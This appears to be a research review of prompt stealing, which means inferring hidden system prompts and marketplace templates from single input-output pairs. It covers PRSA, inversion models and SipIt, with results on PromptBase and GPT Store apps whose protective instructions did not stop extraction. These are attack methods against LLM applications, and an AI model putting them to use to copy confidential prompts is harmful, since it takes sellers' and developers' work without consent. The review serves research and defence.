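# Inferring a hidden prompt from a single input-output pair: methods, limits and the problem of preserving a prompt's generality

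## What it means to infer a hidden prompt from one example

A prompt is text that directs what a large language model writes. Many prompts are secret. Companies keep their chatbots' prompts to themselves, and sellers on prompt marketplaces disclose the wording only after payment. Inferring a hidden prompt means using text the model has already produced to recover the prompt's wording, or to write another prompt that has the same effect. Often the only evidence available is one input and its output. Researchers largely agree that such a pair reveals something about the prompt, but they disagree about whether it reveals enough to reconstruct an instruction that still works when the input changes.

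### Prompts, templates and inputs

A prompt that someone intends to sell, or to build an application on, has to work many times over, so its author leaves room for a part that changes. In a template the changing part goes into slots, usually in square brackets, such as [product]. A system prompt has no slots. It is a standing instruction that a developer places before every user message in an application, and whatever the user types comes after it. Either way two texts reach the model, a fixed one from the prompt's author and a variable one from the user. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRSA*, a study of prompt stealing, call the fixed text p and the user input x, and write the output y as

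y = F(p, x)

where F is the language model. The outsider sees x and y, sometimes only y, and wants p.

The formula is tidier than the thing it describes. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given p, x and the tokens already on the page. The probability of a whole output of m tokens is the product of these steps:

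P(y | p, x) = P(y₁ | p, x) · P(y₂ | p, x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | p, x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Most services draw at random from these probabilities, so the same p and x can give a different y on the next run. An outsider could therefore have the right prompt and still fail to reproduce the example output word for word. Templates complicate the problem further because their slots are filled before the model receives them, and nothing in the resulting text marks where the seller's words end and the buyer's begin.

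In an example from Yang and colleagues, the hidden template opens with "Generate a [product] copywriting" and asks for colloquial language, an attractive title, emoji icons and relevant tags. The input "Mobile Phone" fills the slot, and the model returns advertising copy for a mobile phone. The researchers then gave this input and output to two OpenAI models and told them to generate the prompt. GPT-3.5 answered, "Create an engaging advertising copy for a 'Mobile Phone'." GPT-4 wrote a longer request for a promotional advertisement for a high-end smartphone that would highlight the phone's features and benefits and appeal to people thinking of upgrading.

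Both reconstructions keep the phone, and neither mentions the colloquial tone, the title, the emoji or the tags. GPT-4's version is arguably worse for advertising other products, such as a laptop or a kettle, because it refers to the phone when describing the audience as well as the subject.

### Where outsiders find a single example

A customer who has read a prompt no longer needs to buy it, so marketplaces publish examples to demonstrate the prompt without showing it. On PromptBase, one of the largest of these sites, listings show a sample input beside a sample output. Some samples reveal more than others. One listing for GPT-5.2 includes the names of the template's slots along with their contents, among them [target_use_case] and [output_preference], so an outsider can see what the template takes as input before reading the output. An older listing, for GPT-3.5, has only loose notes about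 a TikTok training course and its $10,000 budget, and the outsider has to guess which of those details had their own slots. The two listings also state token sizes, 350 and 208 respectively. If those figures count the prompt, an outsider can use them to estimate roughly how long the hidden text is. A few sellers provide more examples. PromptBase's *Copywriting Generator For Ads*, for instance, has a "4 examples" label.

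People do buy and sell prompts, though the trade is modest. Tan, Shen and colleagues report in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts* that the ten most successful sellers on PromptBase had each sold more than 2,400 prompts, at prices from $2.99 to $16.99, and taken in more than $10,000. Yang and colleagues put the catalogue at over 130,000 prompts in 2025. The software directory G2, in its entry *Prompbase* (G2's spelling), now gives over 310,000 across text, image and video, though this figure is second-hand and should be treated with some caution. The site still appears to be in business, since Dubey (2026) recommends it for buying and selling individual prompts in *6 Best AI Prompt Marketplaces (Compared)*, a web company's buying guide updated in November 2026.

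In February, PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription that lowers the price of some prompts. Buyers get ten downloads a month for $14 on an annual plan or $19 on a monthly one, or $1.40 to $1.90 a prompt. Sellers choose which prompts to include, and the default is cheap ones that have not sold for two months. For the included prompts, the money saved by reconstructing one instead of buying it may no longer justify the effort.

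Yang and colleagues consider an outsider at a marketplace who has, or can easily get, four things: the example pair, the prompt's category (email, code, advertisements and so on), access to the same language model, and a collection of public prompts from open websites. The outsider cannot run the hidden prompt on a new input, because the listing is a static page.

In application stores, by contrast, the outsider types the input and so has some control over what the example will reveal. However, commercial applications often allow only a few free interactions, and their developers may add instructions to protect the system prompt. Research on this setting has concentrated on OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that their builders configure with instructions and reference files. A GPT's public page may include its description, category and conversation starters,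 according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. Store users can chat with the GPT but don't have permission to view its settings.

That setting is disappearing. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* announces that custom GPTs are being retired in favour of plugins. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, though they can still use existing ones. Most Enterprise workspaces, which are accounts for large organisations, lost the ability to create them on October 26, 2026, and the standard retirement date for those workspaces is December 11. The change will reach every ChatGPT plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

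Plugins partly keep the underlying arrangement, since a plugin can contain "skills", which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as reusable instructions. But visitors to the plugin directory can review a plugin's skills before installing it, and if they can read the full text, they have nothing left to infer. The free trial is also ending, at least in its old form. OpenAI does not accept trial or demo plugins, and it has replaced screenshots in the directory with example prompts, which are inputs without outputs. Findings about the GPT Store therefore describe a product in its last months, though standing instructions behind a chat window are not unique to that store.

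An outsider has the least information when the output comes from a social network. People post striking outputs on Reddit, Discord or prompt-sharing sites such as FlowGPT and withhold the prompt, which is the setting Tan and colleagues study. Their outsider has y but no separate x. The outsider usually also knows which model was used, because people tend to mention it when they post, and can run the same model to test a guess. If the copywriting example turned up this way, the outsider would see an advertisement for a mobile phone but would have no direct evidence that the phone had filled a slot in the prompt.

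In all these settings, the outsider practises prompt stealing, which means inferring a prompt from ordinary outputs. Prompt leaking means manipulating an application into disclosing its prompt, so it requires a live application and does not work on a marketplace listing.

### Three different goals

"Recovering the prompt" can mean several things, and a method that does well at one may do badly at another. Write p̂ for the recovered prompt, the outsider's reconstruction. The outsider might want:

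- the exact text, so that p̂ = p;
- a prompt that reproduces the one output, so that F(p̂, x) ≈ y;
- a prompt that does the same job on new inputs, so that F(p̂, x′) ≈ F(p, x′) for inputs x′ other than the example.

It is easy to write a prompt that only reproduces the one output. A prompt that contains the whole phone advertisement and tells the model to copy it will do so almost perfectly, but it will produce the same advertisement when the user asks about laptops. A prompt that does the same job on new inputs does not need the hidden prompt's exact text. "Write chatty ad copy for [product] with a catchy headline, emoji and hashtags" has few words in common with the hidden template and would probably serve a buyer just as well.

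The exact text would be enough for everything else, except that an outsider who recovers the filled version, with "Mobile Phone" in place of the slot, must still work out which two words to remove. They have every word the model received, but not the location of the slot. Finding it is easy when the listing shows the input, but may not be on a social network, where the input is missing.

A buyer pays for a prompt that works on new inputs. PromptBase describes its product as "a flexible template that you can customize", and gives the example of a vintage travel poster prompt that a buyer can adapt to any landmark by changing the placeholder. The example output is already on the listing, where anyone can copy it without paying. A recovered prompt's commercial value therefore depends on its generality, which is its ability to do the hidden prompt's job on other inputs.

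Generality is also the property that the outsider is worst placed to check. Yang and colleagues first define the adversary's goal as finding the prompt that maximises

M(F(p̂, x), y)

where M measures how similar two outputs are in meaning, syntax and structure. This is reproduction of the one output, and an outsider can compute it: run the candidate on the example input, compare the result with the example output, adjust, repeat. When the same researchers turn to generality, they write a similar expression over many pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of the hidden prompt. Those further outputs are precisely what a marketplace outsider does not have. A researcher who has bought the hidden prompt can try both prompts on a held-out input, one that played no part in the reconstruction, and see whether the outputs agree. The outsider can try only the reconstruction, and has to judge from general knowledge whether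 its laptop advertisement resembles the one that the hidden template would have given.

### From many pairs to one

Researchers first inferred instructions from examples to help people write prompts. In instruction induction, they gave a language model several input-output pairs from one task and had it state the instruction that connects them. Automatic prompt engineering turned this into a search. APE has a model propose many candidate instructions and keeps those that score best on example pairs. The later OPRO method shows the model its earlier candidates and their scores so that it can write better ones. Yang and colleagues used a lightly modified version of OPRO as a baseline for prompt stealing.

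People who use these methods are working on their own task. They have many pairs on which to test a candidate instruction, and they will accept any that scores well, whether or not anyone ever wrote it as a prompt. Having many pairs also helps separate what comes from the template from what comes from the inputs. If advertisements for a phone, a laptop and a kettle are all chatty and full of emoji, the chattiness and the emoji very likely come from the template, while the battery life and the boiling time come from the inputs. With the phone advertisement alone, any feature could have come from the template, the input, or the model's own habits when it writes advertisements.

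Research on prompt stealing studies how much of a hidden prompt an outsider can infer from a single input-output pair. The outsider needs another source of information for whatever the pair doesn't reveal. Yang and colleagues use regularities among prompts of the same category. Others train an inversion model, which takes outputs and returns the prompt that probably produced them.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

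Researchers score reconstructions by comparing texts automatically. They may compare the recovered prompt with the hidden prompt, which tests its fidelity, or compare the outputs of the two prompts, which tests its functionality. Much the same measures serve for both comparisons:

- *Exact match* is the share of recovered prompts that are identical to the hidden prompt.
- *BLEU* counts how many of the short word sequences in one text, usually of one to four words, also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for being too short.
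- *METEOR* pairs up individual words, accepts word stems and synonyms as matches, and lowers the score when the matching words come in a different order.
- *ROUGE-L* finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and relates its length to the length of the texts.
- *BERTScore* pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, using numerical representations that depend on context, and averages the similarities.
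- *Cosine similarity of embeddings* turns each whole text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two: a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way.

An inferred prompt's score depends heavily on the measure used. GPT-3.5's line about the mobile phone shares only the word "a" with the hidden template. It scores zero on exact match and close to zero on BLEU and ROUGE-L, but somewhat higher on embedding similarity because both texts ask for advertising copy. It may score higher still if a researcher compares outputs using only the example input, since both prompts produce a phone advertisement. The missing slot lowers its score only when the researcher puts a laptop into the template and runs both prompts again.

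## The case for asking a language model, guided by the prompt's category

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both left out the tone, title, emoji and tags when they reconstructed the copywriting template. This looks like a fixable mistake to researchers who favour asking a general language model. The phone advertisement presumably contained evidence of these features, but the models missed it because their instructions didn't include the features that a prompt's author is likely to specify for an advertisement. If the instructions include them, one input-output pair may be enough to infer the prompt.

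The argument only works if prompts leave traces in outputs, and usually they do. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, wrote three system prompts for each of eight benchmarks: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. They ran these on four commercial models and measured how much of the variation in the outputs was associated with the choice of prompt. The average was 24.4%, excluding one benchmark with faulty data. The figure was 42.9% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its working, but only 1.7% for MMLU, a set of exam questions whose answers are much the same whatever the prompt. A prompt has more room to affect advertising copy than a quiz answer. Still, telling the outputs of two known prompts apart is much easier than writing down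 an unseen prompt.

### Classifying the prompt before reconstructing it

Sha and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to give the model some guidance. They asked ten frequent ChatGPT users what kinds of prompts they write and sorted the replies into three types. A direct prompt just asks a question, a role-based prompt tells the model to answer as somebody, such as an etymologist, and an in-context prompt puts a few worked examples before the question. Sha and Zhang then trained a classifier on 500 prompts and their answers to predict a prompt's type from its answer. If the prediction is "role-based", a second classifier picks one of 15 roles. If it is "in-context", another estimates how many examples the prompt contained.

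To reconstruct the prompt, ChatGPT reads the answer and writes a question that would probably have led to it. For a direct prompt, that question is the whole reconstruction. For a role-based prompt, the system adds a line assigning the predicted role. For an in-context prompt, it has ChatGPT generate the predicted number of similar questions and answers.

With ChatGPT's answers on the question-answering dataset RetrievalQA, the first classifier identified the prompt's type 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The second identified the role 73.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for guessing. For role-based prompts, knowing the role raised the average embedding similarity between the answers to the original and recovered prompts from 0.616 to 0.703. For in-context prompts, adding invented examples to the question ChatGPT had recovered lowered that similarity from 0.712 to 0.523.

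The role result is also weaker than it looks. ChatGPT had chosen each role to suit the question, and when Sha and Zhang assigned roles at random instead, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 8.7%, barely above guessing. They take this to mean that an ill-fitting role does little to improve an answer. A simpler explanation is that the classifier was recognising the answer's subject. An answer about the origin of the word "pizza" suggests an etymologist whether or not the prompt mentioned one.

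Most of these prompts were single questions with nothing for a buyer to change, so Sha and Zhang had no occasion to test generality. One original was a question about where film-makers find newborn babies, and ChatGPT reconstructed it as a question about how films and television portray newborns. The reconstruction gets the subject right, which is most of what such a prompt contains, but in the copywriting template the subject is the only part the buyer replaces.

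Yang and colleagues make this complaint too, and add that the method relies entirely on a language model's ability to reason backwards, which they consider weak. Their evidence includes research on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. That research concerns facts learned in training, but here the model has the whole output in its context, so it is not a strong reason for pessimism. Their own experiments with plain asking are more relevant.

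### Why the category can stand in for missing examples

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent reconstructions like the one full of phones by telling the model that the prompt should not be specific to the example input, but the problem persisted. They concluded that the model could not distinguish the prompt's instructions from the input's content, especially where the two overlap. They then looked for a pattern in what the model was missing.

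They collected about 500 public prompts from different developers and categories, and had GPT-3.5 reconstruct each one from its input-output pair, using the same plain request as in the phone example. They then ran each original and its reconstruction, and a language model scored how far the two outputs differed on each of ten factors: characteristic, topic, argument, structure, style, tone, purpose, sentence type, audience and background.

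To see whether reconstructions of prompts in the same category went wrong in the same way, the researchers used t-SNE, a technique that plots points with many coordinates in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Prompts from the same category tended to land close together. Reconstructions of email prompts, for instance, mainly got the topic, style and logical structure wrong. Some categories overlapped, and a few prompts landed away from their own group, such as health prompts that were partly about food.

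A t-SNE plot is not strong evidence by itself, because the apparent gaps between clusters depend partly on the technique's settings, and Yang and colleagues give no figure for how well the categories separate. If the pattern is real, though, public prompts from the same category can help an outsider who has only one input-output pair from the hidden template. The outsider knows the text of these public prompts and can generate as many outputs from them as the budget allows. Having the model reconstruct them shows which features it tends to miss in that category. The outsider can then direct the model to those features in the hidden template's output.

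The method takes only a set of headings from the public prompts. These may show that tone matters in advertising prompts, but the particular tone still has to be inferred from the advertisement on the listing. The method may therefore work on a hidden prompt unlike any in the public collection.

Attributing an output's tone to the prompt is still a guess. A chatty advertisement might come from a template that doesn't mention tone, because the model writes chatty advertisements by default. In that case, adding an instruction to be chatty probably does little harm. The guess causes errors when the tone came from the input. If the original template matches the tone to the product, it would produce a sober advertisement for a funeral plan, but the recovered prompt would produce a chatty one.

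### How PRSA finds the factors

PRSA implements the idea in two phases. The generation phase uses category factors to write a recovered prompt, and a pruning phase then masks words that are closely related to the example input. Much of the generation phase happens before the outsider looks at the hidden prompt's listing.

Yang and colleagues started by gathering about 50 public prompts in each of 18 categories, among them advertisements, code, email, music and travel. A language model invented a suitable input for each prompt, such as the name of a product, and running the prompt on that input gave the output. For these prompts, then, the researchers knew p, x and y. The procedure works through them as follows:

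1. A language model drafts a recovered prompt from the input and output alone.
2. The target model, meaning the one for which the hidden prompt was written, runs the draft on the same input.
3. The target model compares the new output with the original one and gives each factor a similarity score s out of 10. The factor's loss is 10 − s.
4. Any factor with a loss above 1 goes on the category's list, a.
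5. The procedure moves on to the next pair with the current list added to the drafting instructions, and it passes through the whole collection several times.

The aim is to find the list that brings the outputs closest together on average:

a* = argmaxₐ E[M(yᵢ, F(p̂ᵢ, xᵢ))], where p̂ᵢ = G(xᵢ, yᵢ, a)

Here G is the model that writes the drafts, E is the average over the category's pairs, and M is the measure of similarity between outputs. Yang and colleagues call the list "prompt attention", but it is unrelated to the attention mechanism inside a language model. The procedure learns only a list of words and doesn't change the model's parameters.

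The steps are less strict than the formula. They add a factor to the list when two outputs differ on it, whether or not this improves later drafts, and they never remove one. The threshold is low, since a similarity score of 8 out of 10 is enough to add a factor. The list might therefore grow until it contained every factor, in which case a researcher could avoid the expense by writing it by hand.

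Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the learned lists with one general checklist, with entries such as theme, structure, tone, vocabulary and audience. The recovered prompts' outputs then had a semantic similarity of 0.71 and a syntactic similarity of 0.69 to the hidden prompts' outputs, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 with the learned lists. The learned lists evidently work better, but it is hard to say whether this is because they are more specific or because they leave out distractions.

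Once the list exists, the outsider can apply it to the hidden prompt's single pair. For each factor, the model describes in a sentence how the example output handles that factor. It then writes a recovered prompt from the input, the output and these descriptions. Suppose the list for advertisements contains tone, structure and style. The model might describe the phone advertisement's tone as casual, its structure as a catchy title followed by short paragraphs and tags, and its style as heavy on emoji. A prompt based on these descriptions would include most of what the plain request missed. The prompt might still be about phones, which is why PRSA has a pruning phase.

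The public collection can be small. Semantic similarity stopped improving at around 12 public prompts per category and syntactic similarity at around 10, and even two to four gave usable results. The collection also does not need to contain anything close to the hidden prompt. For each of 200 purchased prompts, Yang and colleagues had a language model write 20 very similar prompts and 20 dissimilar ones, and then ran PRSA with each set. The similar prompts gave only slightly higher scores.

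That answers the suspicion that PRSA succeeds by finding near-copies of commercial prompts on free websites. It also makes the category's contribution a little less clear, because if dissimilar prompts do almost as well as similar ones, prompts from another category might too. Yang and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would be to use the factors for email on advertising prompts. Their comparison with the general checklist comes closest, and in it the factors learned for the category did better.

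### Results on purchased prompts

For the main test, the researchers bought 360 prompts from PromptBase, 20 in each of the 18 categories, half for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. PRSA reconstructed each prompt from the single input-output pair on its listing, using the model the prompt was written for. The researchers then ran the original and the reconstruction on two test inputs, several times each, and compared the outputs.

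The PRSA paper compares its method with three others. The first was Sha and Zhang's, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description because the code was not public. Instead of using a classifier to identify the type of prompt, they had the model attempt every type and kept the best attempt, which should, if anything, have improved the method's results. The second was OPRO, a search method that uses a model to write prompts, limited here to a single input-output pair. The third was output2prompt, an inversion model that normally takes many outputs but was given only one.

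On the prompts for GPT-3.5, PRSA's semantic similarity averaged 0.76 across the categories, compared with 0.56 for the best other method. The advantage was largest for translation prompts (0.74 against 0.46) and smallest for code (0.61 against 0.56). Code doesn't seem inherently difficult, because PRSA reached 0.80 on the code prompts for GPT-4.

An average can hide many failures, so Yang and colleagues also counted how many recovered prompts produced outputs that passed fixed thresholds for similarity in meaning, syntax and structure. The table gives these success rates and those from their test on OpenAI's GPT Store, where they added a prompt leaking method called PLEAK.

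| Method | 180 prompts for GPT-3.5 | 180 prompts for GPT-4 | 100 GPT Store applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 52% |
| Classify, then reconstruct | 6.7% | 17.8% | 14% |
| OPRO with one pair | 4.4% | 17.2% | 16% |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| PLEAK | not applicable | not applicable | 31% |

The 46.1% in the paper's abstract is for GPT-4 prompts only. Across both halves, PRSA copied about 140 of the 360 prompts, or 39%. That is far better than any of its rivals, but PRSA still failed to copy most of the sellers' prompts.

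Besides using these thresholds, the researchers asked twenty volunteers, half of them with doctorates in information security, to rate outputs for 50 of the prompts without knowing which method had produced them. PRSA received the highest median rating. The volunteers complained that the other methods' prompts often carried content from the example input into new situations. Some also found that PRSA's outputs did not fully match the meaning of the hidden prompt's outputs.

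GPT-4 also rated the outputs on five dimensions, and the largest gains were in whether the output contained what it should. For prompts written for GPT-3.5, PRSA scored 7.10 out of 10 on completeness, compared with 4.32 for the best rival. The gain in tone was smaller, from 7.59 to 9.18, possibly because a model that writes advertisements tends to sound like an advertiser whatever the prompt leaves out.

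Yang and colleagues tried a much simpler approach, which combined a prompt's public description with the section titles in its output and asked for a text that fit both. Most of these attempts failed. Many outputs had no clear section titles, and prompts that fit one output often did not work for other inputs. This suggests that PRSA gets more from the example than its section titles.

Asking a language model is also cheap. Yang and colleagues divide the total spent on language model services by the number of successes, which gives 5 cents for each GPT-3.5 prompt that PRSA copied and 48 cents for each GPT-4 prompt. The figures rise to 8 and 51 cents if the outsider has to rent computing power. The average prices of the prompts were $3.77 and $4.15, so a successful copy cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the price.

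This calculation includes the money spent on failed reconstructions, but not the effort of identifying them. Someone who reconstructs three GPT-3.5 prompts can expect about one to work, with no sure way to tell which. The saving is also smaller for prompts in PromptBase's new subscription, where 48 cents would be a quarter to a third of the price.

### Results in the GPT Store

The second test covered 100 popular applications in the GPT Store, all of which claimed to have instructions protecting their system prompts. The researchers asked each application questions likely to show what it could do and used the replies as example outputs. PRSA succeeded with 52 of the applications. The protective instructions seem to have done little to stop PRSA, presumably because they tell the application to refuse requests for its prompt, and PRSA can learn from the answers the application gives any user.

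One of the applications was Math, which had over a million conversations and had ranked third in the store's education category. The recovered prompt's outputs had a semantic similarity of 0.85 to the real application's, against 0.70 for the best rival. While working on Math, Yang and colleagues found that entering 4 in calculator mode started a story in ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. Math's public description does not mention this Easter egg. Math's developers confirmed the recovered prompt. They later updated the application, and Yang and colleagues report on their project page that the trigger has probably changed from 4 to 6.

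The Easter egg is impressive, but it is odd evidence for inference from a single pair, because an ordinary exchange about algebra would contain no trace of it. The researchers may have happened to type a 4 in calculator mode, or the application's description of itself may have mentioned the Easter egg. PRSA can ask a live application, unlike a marketplace listing, to describe itself in as many sentences as possible, and use the reply to fill in the category factors. Yang and colleagues do not say how the Easter egg was found.

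Asking an application to describe itself is close to the boundary between prompt stealing and prompt leaking. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), stealing mainly lets an outsider imitate an application's function, while leaking can also expose sensitive instructions. An application that summarises its own purpose and rules may be paraphrasing its system prompt. Yang and colleagues do not give separate success rates with and without the self-description, so the 52% figure does not isolate how much an outsider can infer from one input and its output. The marketplace figures, which are lower, are better evidence of that.

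The store results do show that the method can cope with unusual applications. Global Travel Planner, which had over 10,000 conversations, usually replied in Chinese. The inversion model output2prompt, which was trained on English text, sometimes returned gibberish. PRSA, which used a general language model to read the replies, reached a semantic similarity of 0.83, and the developers also confirmed that recovered prompt. A general model's broad knowledge of languages and genres is one of the better reasons for asking one.

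### Whether current models would do better

All of these results come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The difference between the two gives some idea of how much a better model helps the method. PRSA's success rate on marketplace prompts rose from 31.7% with GPT-3.5 to 46.1% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 prompts were different and might have been easier to infer. But output2prompt, which used the same inversion model on both sets, improved only from 8.3% to 8.9%, so most of PRSA's gain probably came from the better model.

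If that trend has continued, current models should reconstruct prompts more often than PRSA did in 2025, but they may no longer need category factors. The two methods that use a language model without such factors improved even faster, in relative terms, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sha and Zhang's method rose from 6.7% to 17.8%, and OPRO rose from 4.4% to 17.2%. A current model might well list the tone, emoji and tags in a phone advertisement without being told to look for them. The case for asking a language model would then be stronger than Yang and colleagues made it, but their category factors would matter less.

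Inferring a prompt seems to work better with the model that wrote the output, even when a more capable model is available. Yang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each reconstruct prompts intended for the other. GPT-4 reached a semantic similarity of 0.73 on GPT-3.5's prompts, against 0.79 for GPT-3.5 itself, while GPT-3.5 reached 0.75 on GPT-4's prompts, against 0.80 for GPT-4. An outsider who doesn't know which model a seller used can still get reasonable results, but using the newest model may not make up for the mismatch.

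The obvious experiment would be to buy some prompts, give a current model one input-output pair from each, and compare a plain request with one that includes category factors. Recent research has come close to this experiment but has not run it. Li and Klabjan, in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, also use a language model without any special training, and combine it with an optimisation process that needs only a few outputs. *PTP* (2026) describes a new inversion method and compares it with output2prompt on a small Qwen model, but does not include PRSA. Femepid and colleagues (2026), in *PromptMN*, asked Claude Fable 5 to work out prompts for a simple video game and found that the format of the request strongly affected the kind of prompt it returned. They started from a description of the game they wanted, so they had no hidden prompt to check the results against.

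The closest thing to a test on newer models is a recognition task. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) showed language models a text and several paraphrases of a question, and asked which paraphrase had produced the text. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 61%, with Grok 4.1 Fast scoring highest and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scoring 46%. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the number of choices. The main text describes five, so guessing would score 20%, but the instructions in the appendix list three, so guessing would score 33% and the lowest result would be barely better than chance.

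Low scores on this task would do little to weaken the case for asking. The candidates were paraphrases of one another, so a model could pick the wrong one even if it had correctly inferred what the prompt asked for. The researchers also told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning first, a restriction no outsider would accept. Their more relevant finding is that, across all four tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. That agrees with what Yang and colleagues saw when they swapped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggests that access to the seller's own model may still be useful.

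## The case for training a model to run from outputs back to prompts

An outsider with access to the seller's model can run it on thousands of known prompts and record each prompt with its output. The outsider can then train a second model on these pairs to infer the prompt from the output. Researchers who favour this approach think a model should learn inversion from examples of inversion. GPT-4 and its successors learned to continue text, so any ability they have to infer a prompt from its output is a by-product.

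There is a mathematical reason to expect training to help. Write q for the whole prompt as the model received it, with the input already in its slot. By Bayes' theorem,

P(q | y) ∝ P(y | q) · P(q)

The first factor on the right is how likely the prompt makes the output, and the second is how likely anyone is to write that prompt. A search for the prompt that best reproduces y uses only the first factor. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) tried such a search on 371 factual questions and answers. The ten-token prompts it found were gibberish, but they often made the answer more likely than the real question did. Rewarding fluent text did not fix this when the search started from random tokens. The researchers got readable questions from a sampling method that started with a guess from a model fine-tuned to write questions from answers. An inversion model trained on real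 prompts learns both factors together, since its examples show how the target model responds and what people tend to ask.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, add the practical argument that a trained inversion model runs on an outsider's own computer and doesn't change. An outsider who instead asks a general model for help depends on the company that runs it, which may change the model or have it refuse such requests.

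### Reading a prompt from probabilities

The first inversion models used far more information than a marketplace listing reveals. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) worked from the probabilities that a model computes for the next token after the prompt. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, computes 32,000 of these, one for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers suspected that these probabilities retain traces of the whole prompt. To check, they replaced one word near the beginning of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the original and edited versions' next-token probabilities at later points in the text. The KL divergence, a measure of difference that gives most weight to likely tokens, could fall almost to zero, but a bit-by-bit comparison still showed differences, many of them in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

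Their method, logit-to-text, cuts the list into 42 pieces and feeds them to T5-base, a pre-trained model with 222 million parameters. T5's encoder reads the input and its decoder writes the output. Morris and colleagues trained the model on Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.33 million prompts. It recovered exactly the original wording of 26.6% of prompts held back from training when tested on the base version of Llama 2, and 23.4% on the chat version.

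Its mistakes are interesting for anyone who wants a template. For a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, it returned a question with the same structure but different names, about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with the phone advertisement, keeping the phone and losing the instructions.

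Morris and colleagues also trained a T5 model on a single text output per prompt instead of the probabilities. It recovered no prompts exactly, and its Token F1 was 65.1 out of 100, compared with 75.8 for logit-to-text. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that belong in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that were recovered. This comparison is a fairly clean measure of what the outsider loses by seeing only text, at least with that model and training set.

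Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities at many steps of the output, because a model may not reveal some parts of a prompt until later. Feeding 32,000 numbers per step into an inversion model would be impractical, but most of them are redundant. A language model computes its probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, its final hidden state h. If wᵢ is the fixed list of weights for token i, then for any two tokens

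log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each log-ratio is therefore a linear function of h, and a few thousand of them contain all the information in h. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 probabilities would replace the full set of 100,277.

The PILS method recovered 51% of Instructions-2M prompts exactly from 64 steps of Llama 2 Chat's output. On a separate set of code prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. For Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, the best result on Instructions-2M was 33%.

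PILS did much worse on system prompts, scoring 10.8 out of 100 on BLEU for those from the GPT Store. Nazir and colleagues suggest one reason is that developers train chat models not to reveal system messages. PILS's unfamiliarity with system prompts must also be part of the reason, because fine-tuning it on only 50 of them raised the score to 16.4.

An outsider looking at a listing can't use any of this, because the listing shows words without probabilities. Even with a live application, the outsider would need an interface that reveals probabilities or lets users adjust them, and some companies have withdrawn that option. PILS also transferred badly between models. When trained on Llama 2's probabilities, it reached a Token F1 of 38 on outputs from Mistral 7B Instruct, while output2prompt, which reads only text, reached 61. Nazir and colleagues think that an inversion model has to learn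 more general clues when it works from text.

### Why a one-to-one map does not make text invertible

Recovery can be perfect when the model's internal states are available. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. The theorem applies to standard transformers, the design behind most language models, when they start from random parameters and are trained for any finite number of steps.

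The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and considers the distance between their final states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations inside a transformer are smooth enough that d is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set that a randomly chosen θ has zero probability of landing in. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one θ that separates the two prompts, then show that training cannot move θ into that set. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no pair with the same state.

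The SipIt algorithm uses this result to recover a prompt from the model's internal states. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SipIt can work through the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed state, keeps it, and moves on to the second. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, it needs at most T × V trials. In a test on the small model GPT-2 with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

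SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. The theorem in *Language Models are Injective* implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. Their result could suggest that inversion is now only a computing problem for an outsider who has the states, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes it that way. That conclusion would be a mistake for an outsider who has only the text.

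PILS shows that little information is lost between the hidden state and the probabilities. Much more is lost when the model samples one token and discards the probabilities. Suppose one prompt asks for a "colloquial" phone advertisement and another for an "informal" one, and the first word is "Meet" with a probability of 31% under the first prompt and 30% under the second. The hidden states differ, so SipIt would tell the prompts apart. But someone who sees only "Meet" learns almost nothing about which prompt produced it.

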